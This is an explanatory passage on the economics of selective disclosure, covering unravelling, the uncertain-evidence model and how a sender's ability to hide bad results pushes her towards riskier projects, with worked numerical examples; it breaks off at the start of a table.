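# Selective disclosure by biased information providers and its effect on risky research and project choices

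## What are biased information providers, and what does their silence reveal?

A biased information provider is a person or organisation that has, or can gather, information about something and gains when others think well of it, whatever the truth is. Company managers, politicians and researchers are often in this position because they report on projects they chose and ran themselves. Disclosure theory, the branch of economics that studies what such people reveal and withhold, dates from around 1980. Its oldest result is that nobody gains by hiding facts that everyone knows they hold. Much of the later work is about when this result fails. When it does, people can hide bad outcomes, and that option can change which projects they choose.

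Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, start with a manager who chooses a project for her firm without investors seeing which one. Before the profits become public, she may receive private figures on how the project is going. The firm's stock price depends on the profits investors expect, and her own payoff depends partly on that price and partly on the actual profits. She publishes the early figures if they are good but may withhold them if they are poor, so investors have to decide what to infer when she announces nothing. An incumbent politician who can publicise a policy's progress before an election faces much the same situation, as does an entrepreneur who must sell part of an unfinished project to a venture capitalist.

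Papers in this field use various names for the sender and the receiver. The sender, here the manager, has or can gather the information and gains from what others believe. The receiver, here the investors, forms a belief from what the sender shows and acts on it. A sender is biased when her payoff rises as the receiver's belief becomes more favorable, regardless of the truth.

Receivers in these models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose investors think a good and a bad quarter equally likely, and know that managers make an early announcement after 80% of good quarters and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 quarters, 40 good ones and 10 bad ones are followed by an early announcement. An announcement therefore raises the probability of a good quarter from 50% to 80% (40 out of 50), and silence lowers it to 20%. Announcements and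 silences are equally common, so the two beliefs average out at the investors' original 50%. More generally, if a receiver knows how the sender behaves and applies the rule correctly, a piece of news can move her belief up or down, but the sender cannot raise it on average.

The 80% and 20% in that example were assumptions. In a full model, they result from the manager's choices, which depend on how she expects investors to react, and their reaction depends on what they think she does. Economists resolve this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's and the receiver's beliefs are correct on average. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave a practical reason for the condition on beliefs. An employer who hires every year sees how the recruits turn out and corrects any belief that the results contradict, so the only beliefs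 that last are those Spence called self-confirming.

### Four ways to influence a belief

What a sender can achieve depends on what she is able to do, and the theory distinguishes four cases.

In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender would like the receiver to act as if it were 1/20 higher than it is, the most informative equilibrium has just three messages: below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, and above 7/15. That sender still wants a different action for each truth, whereas the manager above wants investors to hold the highest possible belief in every case. She would always send whichever message impressed investors most, so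 they would learn nothing from it.

Costly signalling works through actions that are more expensive for some senders than for others. In an example of Spence's, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without education. A strong worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the strong study, and education reveals ability even though it adds nothing to output in this example. Both groups are worse off than they would be without signalling, when everyone would earn the average, 1.5.

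A sender with verifiable evidence can show it or withhold it, but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, founded this approach. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes it from cheap talk by the restriction that agents can withhold information but not lie. In practice, this restriction comes from auditors, product demonstrations, and laws against false advertising.

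The last way is persuasion by a test. The sender chooses the test before anyone knows the result and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. She can therefore influence others only through the test's design, such as how easy it is to pass. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the general theory.

The manager's case falls under verifiable evidence because she holds figures that outsiders could check and has not promised in advance to publish them.

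### Unravelling

Suppose first that everyone knows the manager has the figures. Her project has turned out to be worth 0, 3 or 6, and investors consider these values equally likely. She can prove the value at no cost or say nothing.

1. Imagine that managers never disclose. Silence then carries no information, and investors value a silent firm at the average of all three, which is 3. A manager with a 6 gets 3 by staying silent and 6 by disclosing, so she discloses.
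2. Investors understand this. A silent firm can now be worth only 0 or 3, and they value it at 1.5. A manager with a 3 now does better by disclosing.
3. Only the 0 is left. Investors value a silent firm at 0, and the manager with a 0 gets 0 whether she speaks or not.

Economists call this unravelling, and it does not depend on there being three levels. Whenever managers with different results stay silent, investors value them all at the group's average. Those with the best result in the group are worth more than that, so they prefer to disclose. This continues until investors take silence to mean the worst result.

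In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a box. He may leave the number off the label or understate it, but he may not exaggerate it. A buyer who sees no number concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box marked "at least six" contains exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them, so he gains nothing by being vague.

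Grossman stressed that his result does not depend on competition, under which good sellers would fairly obviously set themselves apart. He modeled a monopolist whose customers buy only once, because he considered this the case where the temptation to mislead is strongest. The only pressure on this seller to disclose comes from what buyers infer from his silence. If buyers could always make that inference, a law against lying would be enough, and a law compelling disclosure would add little.

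Milgrom proved the point for a salesman who holds any number of separate facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can always report everything, so his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts would. But the buyer is right on average, so her estimates cannot be higher on average than the full facts would justify. Her estimate must therefore match the full facts in every case, which means the salesman has concealed nothing of importance. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

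Milgrom had to exclude the case in which the buyer ignores every report. The salesman then has no reason to say anything useful, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring him. Milgrom ruled this out with the reasonable requirement that the buyer act in her own interest on any report she receives, even one she did not expect.

Milgrom's model also assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". This assumption, which Milgrom pointed out himself, deserves more suspicion because real buyers can rarely verify such a statement. He suggested letting the number of facts the salesman has be random and impossible to check, but did not develop the idea.

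### Where unravelling stops

Disclosure may have a cost. The usual example is a proprietary cost, which arises because published figures help competitors as well as investors. Verrecchia modelled this in 1983. Suppose a project is worth anything between 0 and 6, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs 1. If managers with results below some cutoff t stay silent, silent firms are worth t/2 on average. A manager exactly at the cutoff gets t − 1 if she discloses and t/2 if she does not, and these are equal when t = 2. Managers therefore disclose only results above 2, and investors value a silent firm at 1. Unravelling begins as before but then stops, because a manager with a result of 1.5 would gain only 0.5 by setting herself apart, which is less than the disclosure cost of 1.

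The cost explanation applies only where disclosure would damage the firm, and it does not explain silence about information that competitors could not use. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) also note in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* that measures of proprietary cost do not correlate consistently with how often firms disclose.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. If the salesman has twenty test results and the buyer has time for five, there is an equilibrium in which he shows her the best five. She knows he does this and assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the weakest result she sees. Her beliefs are correct on average, but she never sees most of the evidence. She cannot punish the salesman for leaving results out, because her own limit forces him to omit some.

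Bertomeu and colleagues find that investors who read reports inaccurately can give weak firms more reason to disclose. In their model, firm values follow a bell curve, disclosure has a cost, and investors receive the disclosed value plus a random error. Investors know that every firm that discloses lies above a cutoff but cannot tell exactly where, so on average they overvalue a firm just above it. This gives weak firms an additional reason to disclose. If the cost is low enough, there is no cutoff and every firm discloses despite the cost. This is the only equilibrium when, for example, the cost and the typical error are each as large as one standard deviation of firm value.

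At higher costs their model has two equilibria, one with little disclosure and one with a great deal, and in the second, raising the cost increases disclosure. That last result is less general than it may seem. In the bell-curve version a firm's value can be arbitrarily bad, so receivers can draw arbitrarily bad conclusions from silence, but when values have a floor the mechanism works only over a limited range of costs. Bertomeu and colleagues also leave open which equilibrium a market would settle on, though firms would typically prefer the one with less disclosure. These details don't affect the main point that inaccurate reading does not by itself explain why senders stay silent, so long as receivers know that they read inaccurately and still draw the right conclusion from silence. Experiments can test whether real people draw that conclusion.

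The simplest remaining reason for silence is that the sender may have nothing to show. The figures may not be in yet, or the trial may have been inconclusive. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, when releasing it would move the firm's share price but not change its future earnings. Proprietary costs cannot explain that silence. In the model that came from his paper and that Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, the manager has evidence only with some probability, and investors cannot see whether she has it.

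A manager who has no news cannot prove it, an assumption that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022) make explicit in *The Kind of Silence*. Her claim that no news had arrived would not be credible, because a manager with bad figures would say the same. This matters because if she could prove it, she would. Every remaining silence would then conceal something, and unravelling would start again.

This is the uncertain-evidence model, and it suits people who run projects better than the alternatives do. It assumes only that a project sometimes gives its owner nothing to report, which will be familiar to anyone who has run one. It doesn't require publication to be costly or the receiver to be confused.

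### The belief after silence

In a simple example, a fixed project pays 0 or 6 with equal chance, so its expected value is 3. The sender obtains proof of the result with the same probability q whether the result is good or bad. She cares only about the receiver's belief. If she shows the proof, the receiver believes it. If she shows nothing, the outcome he expects is written x̂ (read "x-hat").

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the sender's best conduct is to disclose any result above x̂ and withhold any result below it. Since x̂ lies somewhere between 0 and 6, she shows a 6 and hides a 0. Silence can then come about in two ways:

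- She has no evidence. This happens with probability 1 − q, and the project is then worth 3 on average.
- She has proof of a 0 and hides it. This happens with probability q/2, and the project is worth 0.

The belief after silence is the average over these cases, each weighted by how often it occurs:

x̂ = [3(1 − q) + 0 × q/2] / [(1 − q) + q/2] = 6(1 − q)/(2 − q)

| Chance that the sender has evidence (q) | How often she is silent | Share of silences that hide a 0 | Belief after silence (x̂) |
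|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 87.5% | 14% | 2.57 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 33% | 2 |
| 3/4 | 62.5% | 60% | 1.2 |

Silence is bad news at every value of q between 0 and 1. Some silent senders are hiding a failure and none is hiding a success, so x̂ is below 3. It stays above 0 because other silent senders have nothing to show, and half of their projects have succeeded. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski describe the market's discount for silence in the same way, as a weighted average of the possibility that management has no news and the possibility that it is hiding some. As q approaches 1, almost all silent senders are hiding a failure, so x̂ falls to 0 and full unravelling returns. When q is close to 0, the sender almost never has anything to hide, and silence barely lowers x̂ below 3.

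A sender with a failed project stays silent whether or not she has proof of the failure, so the chance of obtaining such proof drops out of the formula. The q in the formula is the chance that a success would have come with proof. The higher it is, the more the receiver learns from silence. Silence is close to an admission of failure in a field where successes are easy to document, but the receiver can conclude very little from it where even a good project often produces nothing presentable for years.

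Concealment does not raise the receiver's belief on average. At q = 1/2, he believes the project is worth 6 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 3, the project's actual average value. Concealment instead moves credit from senders with no evidence to senders who hide a 0. The receiver values both kinds of sender's projects at 2, so a sender hiding a 0 gains 2, while a sender with no evidence, whose project is worth 3 on average, loses 1. The loss occurs twice as often as the gain, so the two cancel out.

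They cancel only if the receiver is right about q. Suppose he thinks that senders have evidence a quarter of the time, when they actually have it three quarters of the time. He then values silence at 2.57, although silent projects are worth 1.2 on average, and his overall belief averages about 3.86 for a project worth 3. A sender can therefore gain by persuading people that she seldom knows how her projects are going. This is a weak point in applying the theory, because outsiders often have little idea what q is.

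When only two results are possible, the sender hides only failure, but when results can fall anywhere in a range, she also hides mediocre ones. Suppose every value between 0 and 6 is again equally likely and the sender has evidence three quarters of the time. She then hides any value below 2. A quarter of all senders have no evidence, and their projects average 3. Another quarter have evidence of a value between 0 and 2 and hide it, and their projects average 1. The two groups are equally large, so silent senders' projects average 2, and a sender therefore prefers silence when her evidence shows a value below 2.

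Receivers in the example are still somewhat sceptical of silence, because the cutoff of 2 gives it the lowest value that any cutoff could. If senders hid only results below 1, silence would be worth about 2.17, because fewer silent senders would be concealing anything. If they hid everything below 3, it would be worth 2.1, because some of the concealed results would be fairly good. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call the general rule the Minimum Principle, under which the market values a silent firm at the lowest level consistent with its beliefs and information. Grossman's buyers also gave silence the lowest value consistent with what they knew, but they knew that the seller had counted the apples.

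The results so far describe a single encounter. Senders who report repeatedly may care about a reputation for candour, because investors who trust a manager to publish bad news as well as good will read less into her silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski analyse a manager who can switch between candid reporting, where she publishes whatever she learns, and what they call sparing reporting, where she publishes only results above a cutoff. If news reaches her rarely enough, there is an equilibrium in which she stays candid for the whole period between two compulsory reports. In other equilibria, reputation only delays concealment. She starts candid but turns sparing before the next compulsory report, and she switches sooner when news is more frequent.

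For a sender who has not yet chosen her project, x̂ is the useful number because bad results cannot pull the receiver's belief below it, while good results count in full. At q = 1/2, proof of a 6 is worth 6 to her, and proof of a 0 is worth 2 because she can withhold it.

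## Why does being able to hide bad results favour riskier projects?

By staying silent about a bad result, the sender keeps the receiver's belief from falling below a floor. This floor helps the sender little if a project nearly always turns out the same way, but a lot if it may turn out very well or very badly. Ben-Porath and colleagues built the main model of how this affects the choice of project by extending the uncertain-evidence model to let the sender choose. Accounting researchers had often noticed the floor in that model, but Ben-Porath and colleagues knew of none who had worked out how it affects risk-taking.

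The model has three stages:

1. The sender chooses a project from a list. Each project is a lottery over outcomes x, none of them below zero. The receiver knows the list but does not see the choice.
2. With probability q₁ the sender obtains proof of the outcome, which she can show or withhold. This probability is the same for every project and every outcome.
3. The receiver forms a belief b, the outcome he expects given what he has seen. The true outcome becomes public later.

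The sender's payoff is αx + (1 − α)b, where α is the weight on the truth. For example, a shareholder may need cash before the outcome, x, is known. She gets the market's estimate, b, if she has to sell early and x if she can wait, so α is the chance that she can wait. A manager with this payoff is serving her shareholders faithfully, so the distortion that follows does not come from the textbook conflict between managers and owners.

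### A certain 4 against a gamble on 6

Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate the model with two projects. G always yields 4, while F yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. G is the first-best project, the available one with the highest expected outcome. Suppose α = 0, so the sender cares only about the receiver's belief.

If the receiver expects her to choose G, he puts silence down to a lack of evidence, and his belief after silence, x̂, is 4. Now suppose she secretly chooses F instead:

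- With probability 1 − q₁ she has no evidence, and he believes 4.
- With probability q₁/2 she has proof of a 0. She hides it, and he believes 4.
- With probability q₁/2 she has proof of a 6. She shows it, and he believes 6.

Switching gives her an average payoff of 4 + q₁, which is more than the 4 she would get from G. The receiver's expectation was therefore wrong, and G cannot be an equilibrium at any q₁ between 0 and 1. This holds even if the sender dislikes risk, because she gets either 4 or 6 by switching.

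F is the same gamble as the fixed project considered earlier, so when q₁ = 1/4, a receiver who expects F values silence at 2.57. A sender who chooses F shows a 6 with probability 1/8 and otherwise gets 2.57, which averages 3. If she switched to G, she would show a 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise get 2.57, which averages 2.93, so she stays with F.

The two projects differ for her only when she has evidence, since without it she gets x̂ either way. With evidence, G gives her 4, and F gives her 6 or x̂, an average of 3 + x̂/2. She therefore prefers F when x̂ is above 2 and G when it is below. If the receiver expects F, x̂ is at least 2 whenever q₁ is at most 1/2. F is then the only equilibrium, because if the receiver thought G at all likely, he would value silence more highly, which would make F more attractive still.

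The sender ends up with 3, although G would have given her 4, so being able to hide a failure lowers her payoff by a quarter. The receiver correctly expects her to choose F, and his belief averages 3, which is what F is worth. She cannot prove she chose G, and announcing it would not help, because a sender who had chosen F would announce the same thing.

### When evidence is more common

At q₁ = 3/4, a receiver who expects F values silence at only 1.2. A sender with evidence then gets either 6 or 1.2 from F, an average of 3.6, so she prefers G. But if he expects G, she prefers F, for the reason already given. Neither expectation can be right, so in equilibrium the sender chooses between F and G at random and the receiver knows the odds. The same equilibrium can also describe a population in which some senders choose F and others choose G.

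Both choices must be equally good for this to last, so x̂ has to be exactly 2. If the sender picks F with probability σ, the belief after silence is

x̂ = (1 − q₁)(4 − σ) / [(1 − q₁) + σq₁/2]

and setting this equal to 2 gives σ = 2(1 − q₁). At q₁ = 3/4, half of all senders choose F. Out of 16 senders:

- Eight choose G. Six of them show a 4, and two have no evidence.
- Eight choose F. Three show a 6, three hide a 0, and two have no evidence.

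Seven senders are silent. Their projects are worth 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 14 in total, or 2 each, as required. The 16 projects together average 3.5. For any q₁ between 1/2 and 1, this average is 2 + 2q₁.

| Chance of evidence (q₁) | Belief after silence (x̂) | Chance that the sender picks F | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.57 | 100% | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 50% | 3.5 |
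| 9/10 | 2 | 20% | 3.8 |

The payoff approaches 4 as q₁ approaches 1, because the receiver is then so suspicious of silence that the sender has little reason to gamble on being able to hide a 0. The result looks odd when evidence is rare, since the sender would choose F for certain even if evidence turned up only 1% of the time. She cares only about the receiver's belief, and her choice has no effect on it in the other 99% of cases, so she bases her choice on the cases where evidence turns up. This result disappears once she also cares about the real outcome.

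### When the sender also cares about the outcome

When α is above 0, the sender loses α by choosing F over G, because the expected outcome is 1 lower. She gains (1 − α)q₁(x̂/2 − 1) through the receiver's belief. She prefers F if the gain is larger than the loss.

In an example with q₁ = 1/4, x̂ is 18/7 and the gain is (1 − α)/14 when the receiver expects F. This gain covers the loss if α is at most 1/15, so she always chooses F in that range. When he expects G, x̂ is 4 and the gain is (1 − α)/4. This no longer exceeds the loss once α reaches 1/5, so she then always chooses G. Between 1/15 and 1/5 she mixes, and the probability of F falls linearly from 1 to 0. At α = 1/10, for example, she picks F three quarters of the time, and the average outcome is 3.25.

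The same steps for any q₁ give the probability of F as

2(1 − q₁)[1 − α(1 + q₁)/q₁]

with values above 1 read as 1 and values below 0 read as 0. At α = 1/10, the sender always chooses G if q₁ is 1/9 or less. The probability of F peaks at 80% when q₁ is 1/3 and then declines towards 0. A small concern for the outcome is therefore enough to keep her honest where evidence is rare, and the receiver's suspicion does most of the work where it is common. The trouble is in the middle.

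In this example, a sender who cares at least as much about the outcome as about the receiver's belief always picks G. This result depends on F sacrificing a quarter of the expected outcome, and smaller sacrifices are harder to deter. If F instead yielded 0 or 7.8, for an average of 3.9, then at q₁ = 1/4 even a sender who put a weight of four fifths on the true outcome could not be relied on to choose G. But little would be lost when she chose F, since the two projects would have almost the same expected outcome.

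A firm could in principle raise α to 1 by paying its manager only for the final outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. First, if the outcome is years away, the manager needs some pay before then, and the firm is unlikely to recover it if the project turns out badly. Second, shareholders who may have to sell early want good news to come out. Even if the original contract didn't reward a high short-run share price, they would have reason to offer such a reward when the manager had good news to publish. A manager who foresees this will act as if the reward had been in the contract from the start.

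### The general result

For any project, a sender who has evidence gets a belief of max(x, x̂), the larger of the true outcome and the belief after silence. Her expected payoff is therefore

αE(x) + (1 − α)[(1 − q₁)x̂ + q₁E max(x, x̂)]

where E stands for the average over the project's possible outcomes. On a graph, max(x, x̂) is flat up to x̂ and then rises one for one with x. Economists call such a curve convex. Spreading outcomes out on both sides of the bend raises the average. The sender behaves like someone who enjoys risk, even though nothing in her preferences favours it.

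The value max(x, x̂) equals x plus the amount, if any, by which x falls short of x̂. For a sender with evidence, the ability to hide it is worth the average shortfall. When the receiver expects G and x̂ is 4, F falls short by 4 half the time, so the ability to hide is worth 2. Adding this to F's average of 3 gives 5, while G never falls short and stays at 4.

*The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (2021), an accounting paper that builds on the model, explains the effect in terms of the cutoff for disclosure. Since the market does not see which project the manager chose, the cutoff is the same for all of them, and a riskier project has more results below it. The paper also identifies a reason to choose safer projects. A manager who learns nothing about her project still has to make further decisions about it, and mistakes in these do less harm if the project is safe.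 Ben-Porath and colleagues leave this out because their sender makes no further decisions after choosing a project.

A wider spread helps the sender only if it reaches across x̂. If x̂ is 2, a project that yields 3 or 5 with equal chance is no better for her than one that yields 4 for certain, because she would show all of these results. The general result therefore needs a stricter condition than the economic definition of "riskier", which is the same expected outcome with more widely spread results.

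Ben-Porath and colleagues call a project R strongly riskier than a project S if the two have the same expected outcome and R has the larger average shortfall below every level z between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In symbols, if R(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that each project's outcome is x or less, the condition is

∫₀ᶻ R(x)dx > ∫₀ᶻ S(x)dx for every such z.

For instance, the gamble on 0 or 6 is strongly riskier than a project whose outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. Both average 3, but for every z between 0 and 6, the gamble's average shortfall below z is z/2, which is larger than the other project's z²/12.

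Their Theorem 1 is that if one available project is strongly riskier than another, the sender never chooses the less risky one in any equilibrium. The result has three conditions. The weight α must be below 1, so that the receiver's belief matters to her. The probability q₁ must be strictly between 0 and 1, so that she sometimes has evidence and is sometimes silent only because she has none. All the available projects must have the same lowest and the same highest possible outcome, which ensures that x̂ lies strictly between the two.

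The proof is short:

1. Suppose the sender chose S with some probability. S would then have to be at least as good for her as R, given the equilibrium value of x̂.
2. The two projects have the same expected outcome, and without evidence both give her x̂. S can therefore be as good as R only if its average of max(x, x̂) is at least as large.
3. Subtracting the expected outcome from both sides leaves the average shortfalls below x̂, so S's would have to be at least as large as R's.
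4. But x̂ lies strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes, and R has the larger shortfall at every such level. This is a contradiction, so she never chooses S.

If two projects have the same expected outcome, choosing the riskier one does not reduce it. But the sender's preference for the riskier project in Theorem 1 is strict, so she will also give up some expected outcome to get more risk. This differs from the closely related problem in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), where a seller decides how to test an asset whose value she cannot change.

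The sender may switch to a riskier project even when doing so lowers the expected outcome by a fifth. Suppose that q₁ = 3/4, α = 0 and the receiver expects a project whose outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, in which case x̂ is 2. To a sender with evidence, this project is worth its mean of 3 plus an average shortfall below x̂ of 1/3, or 3.33. A gamble that yields 6 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has a mean of only 2.4, but its average shortfall is 1.2, so it is worth 3.6 to her and she would switch to it.

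Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when α = 0, the sender can choose a project with a certain outcome with probability 1 in equilibrium only if no other available project has any chance of a better outcome. Suppose the alternative to a certain 4 is a project that pays 5 one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. If the receiver expects the 4, the sender can try the riskier project, hide the result if it fails and show the 5 if it succeeds.

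She may still choose the long shot only rarely. At q₁ = 1/2, she takes it about once in 8,000 choices in equilibrium. If she took it more often, the receiver's suspicion would push x̂ too far below 4 for the long shot to be attractive. The expected outcome falls by about 0.0005, so we cannot infer the size of the loss from the fact that choosing the best project is not an equilibrium.

Guaranteed outcomes also cause a problem if evidence can be wrong. Suppose any reading is possible whatever the true outcome. A receiver who is sure that the sender chose G is also sure that the outcome is 4, so he will attribute a reading of 6 to error. The sender then gains nothing by switching to F, and G becomes an equilibrium after all. This exception depends on the receiver being completely certain. If the safe project had a 1% chance of paying 6 and its other outcomes produced a false reading of 6 one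 time in 10,000, he would be about 99% sure that such a reading was genuine. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that small errors make little difference as long as all projects have the same set of possible outcomes. This condition seems mild for real projects, since few have only one possible result.

### If publication did not depend on the result

It might seem that the distortion comes from the receiver's lack of information. To check this, Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a benchmark in which he sees the outcome with probability q, whatever the outcome is, and the sender has no say in the matter. Her expected payoff is then

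αE(x) + (1 − α)[qE(x) + (1 − q)x̂].

The project she chooses affects her payoff only through its expected outcome, E(x), so she picks the first-best project. The only exception is when α and q are both 0, because then nothing she does affects her payoff.

Consider again the sender with α = 0 whom the receiver expects to choose G. If she switches to F in the benchmark, he sees the outcome with probability q, in which case his belief averages 3. Otherwise his belief is 4, so her payoff is 4 − q. When she controlled disclosure, the same switch gave her 4 + q₁. Being able to hide a 0 turns a loss into a gain of the same size.

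In the benchmark, the sender chooses G even when q is 1% and the receiver learns nothing 99% of the time, because a failure is as likely to come out as a success. A rule that makes senders disclose everything they can would also make the two equally likely to come out, provided that evidence of failure is as likely to exist as evidence of success.

The benchmark result still holds if some projects are easier to observe than others, as long as the chance of publication does not depend on the outcome. The sender will not choose an inferior project just to avoid scrutiny. If she mixed between a better project and a worse one, x̂ would lie between their expected outcomes, so publication would help the better project and hurt the worse one, and she would drop the worse one. If she always chose an inferior project, the receiver would come to expect no more than it is worth, and she would gain by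 switching to a better one.

### How this differs from limited liability

Economists already had a well-known explanation for excessive risk-taking, called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976) described an owner who runs a firm largely on borrowed money. If a risky investment pays off, the owner keeps most of the gain, and if it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own at risk.

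*Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model* (Berg and Heider, 2024) gives a numerical example. A project costs 80, of which the owner puts up 10 and borrows 70. A safe version of the project returns 80, and a risky version returns 60 or 100 with equal chance. If she owes 70, the safe version leaves her with 10, while the risky version leaves her with 30 or nothing, an average of 15. Her extra 5 comes from the lenders, because limited liability prevents them from pursuing her for the missing 10 when the project returns 60.

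Lenders who foresee this ask for 90 instead of 70. They collect 90 if the project returns 100, and 50 if it returns 60, because bankruptcy costs 10. They receive 70 on average, so they break even. The owner put in 10 but gets back either 10 or nothing, an average of 5. As with disclosure, the person who takes the gamble ends up worse off because the other side anticipates it.

Both mechanisms put a floor under the payoff from a bad result. The borrower's floor comes from her contract and the law, and she keeps it even if everyone sees how the project went. The sender has no debt, and her floor comes from the receiver's uncertainty about whether she has evidence, so it drops as he becomes more suspicious.

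The different origins also mean that different remedies work. Jensen and Meckling note that an owner who could pay for the investment out of her own wealth would choose the more valuable one. Paying for it herself would not stop a sender from choosing a risky project because she can hide a bad result. Suppose the owner in Berg and Heider's example has no debt but cares only about how the market values the project, and the market expects the safe version. If she secretly chooses the risky one, she can show a result of 100 and hide a result of 60, so her average payoff is 80 + 10q₁ instead of 80. Publishing every result would remove that incentive, but the indebted owner would still prefer the risky version.

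Evidence on risk-shifting is also a reason for caution about simple one-period arguments of this kind. Berg and Heider surveyed the empirical literature and found that only about a third of the papers supported the idea that more debt leads to more risk-taking. Another third found the opposite, and the rest found that risk first falls and then rises as debt increases. Their explanation is that a firm with moderate debt avoids risk now so that it can still borrow cheaply later. The sender in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model chooses only once, so she has no such reason to avoid risk.

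## How much value is lost, and what changes when an opponent also has evidence?

With a certain 4 and a gamble on 6 to choose from, a sender who cared only about the receiver's belief could lose a quarter of the value available to her. Other lists of projects can cost her more. In their Theorem 2, Ben-Porath and colleagues work out the largest possible loss over all lists of projects. If nobody but the sender can have evidence, her payoff in any equilibrium is at least the share

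R = [α + (1 − α)q₁] / [α + (1 − α)q₁(2 − q₁)]

of what the first-best project would give her. The receiver is right on average, so her average payoff equals the expected outcome of the projects she chooses. R therefore limits the loss of real value as well as the loss to her.

No higher guarantee is possible, because for any α and q₁ some list of projects brings her as close to R as one likes.

| Chance that the sender has evidence (q₁) | α = 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 |
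|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 53% | 83% | 92% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 77% | 86% |
| 3/4 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 9/10 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

For example, if α = 1/4 and q₁ = 1/3, the numerator is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the denominator is 1/4 + 5/12 = 2/3, so she keeps at least 75%.

### Why the sender keeps at least half

When α = 0, the guarantee is 1/(2 − q₁), which is always above one half if she ever has evidence. The reason is easiest to see for a sender who always chooses the same project, A, although another project, B, is first-best:

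1. She chooses A, so A's average of max(x, x̂), the belief she gets when she has evidence, must be at least as high as B's.
2. A's average is at most E_A(x) + x̂, because no outcome is below zero and the larger of two such numbers cannot exceed their sum.
3. B's average is at least E_B(x), which is what she would get by showing every result.
4. Together these give E_A(x) + x̂ ≥ E_B(x).
5. Silence is never good news about A, so x̂ is at most E_A(x). It follows that 2E_A(x) ≥ E_B(x), and A is worth at least half as much as B.

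A 2014 draft by Ben-Porath and colleagues extends the argument to senders who choose at random by applying these steps to the worst project such a sender might pick.

Losses close to one half require an extreme long shot. Suppose q₁ = 1/10, and one project pays 100 with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. Only one sender in 1,000 who chooses it will have a success to show. The alternative pays 1.89 for certain. If the receiver expects the long shot, he values silence at about 0.90. When the sender has evidence, the long shot therefore gives her slightly over 1.89 on average, so she always chooses it and keeps 53% of the first-best payoff.

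A less extreme gamble loses less value. If the risky project paid 0 or 2 with equal chance, she would always choose it only if the certain alternative paid no more than 1.47, so she would keep at least 68% of the value. The percentages in the table are therefore limits, not forecasts. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat the size of the loss in practice as an empirical question.

### If outcomes can fall below zero

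The guarantee assumes that no project can turn out worse than zero. If the worst possible outcome is L, her payoff is at least

R × (first-best payoff) + (1 − R) × L.

She can lose up to a share 1 − R of the difference between the first-best payoff and the worst possible outcome. If the first-best project is worth 4 and the worst outcome is 0, the loss is at most 2. If the worst outcome is −1,000, the loss can approach 502. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the result can be arbitrarily worse than first-best if outcomes have no lower limit.

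In the long-shot example, subtracting 1.5 from every outcome also lowers every belief by 1.5, so the sender's choice stays the same. But she now gives up a certain gain of 0.39 for a project that loses 0.5 on average. The "at least half" guarantee applies to projects that can at worst achieve nothing, not to those that can do serious harm.

### More evidence and more concern for the truth

When α = 0, the guarantee improves steadily as evidence becomes more common. When α is positive, it worsens before it improves. At α = 1/4, for example, it falls from 83% to 75% as q₁ rises from 1/10 to 1/3, then recovers. In general, the guarantee is lowest at q₁ = √α/(1 + √α), where it equals (1 + √α)/2.

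With a positive α, the guarantee is 100% both if she never has evidence and if she always does. In between, it follows the same pattern as the choice between the certain 4 and the gamble on 6, where the sender gambled most at a middling q₁. Choosing a worse project hurts her whether or not she gets evidence, but being able to hide a failure helps her only when she does. As evidence becomes more common, it therefore becomes worthwhile for her to choose even worse projects, until the receiver grows so suspicious of silence that hiding a failure gains her little. Better information about her own projects can thus lower the guarantee if she can still withhold it.

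*The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* also finds that the loss can rise or fall as managers become better informed, but for a different reason. In that paper, better-informed managers take more risks but make fewer of the later mistakes that make risk costly.

A greater weight on the truth raises the guarantee at every q₁ between 0 and 1. It does not improve every equilibrium for a given list of projects. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with three projects:

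| Project | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Chance of the good outcome | Average |
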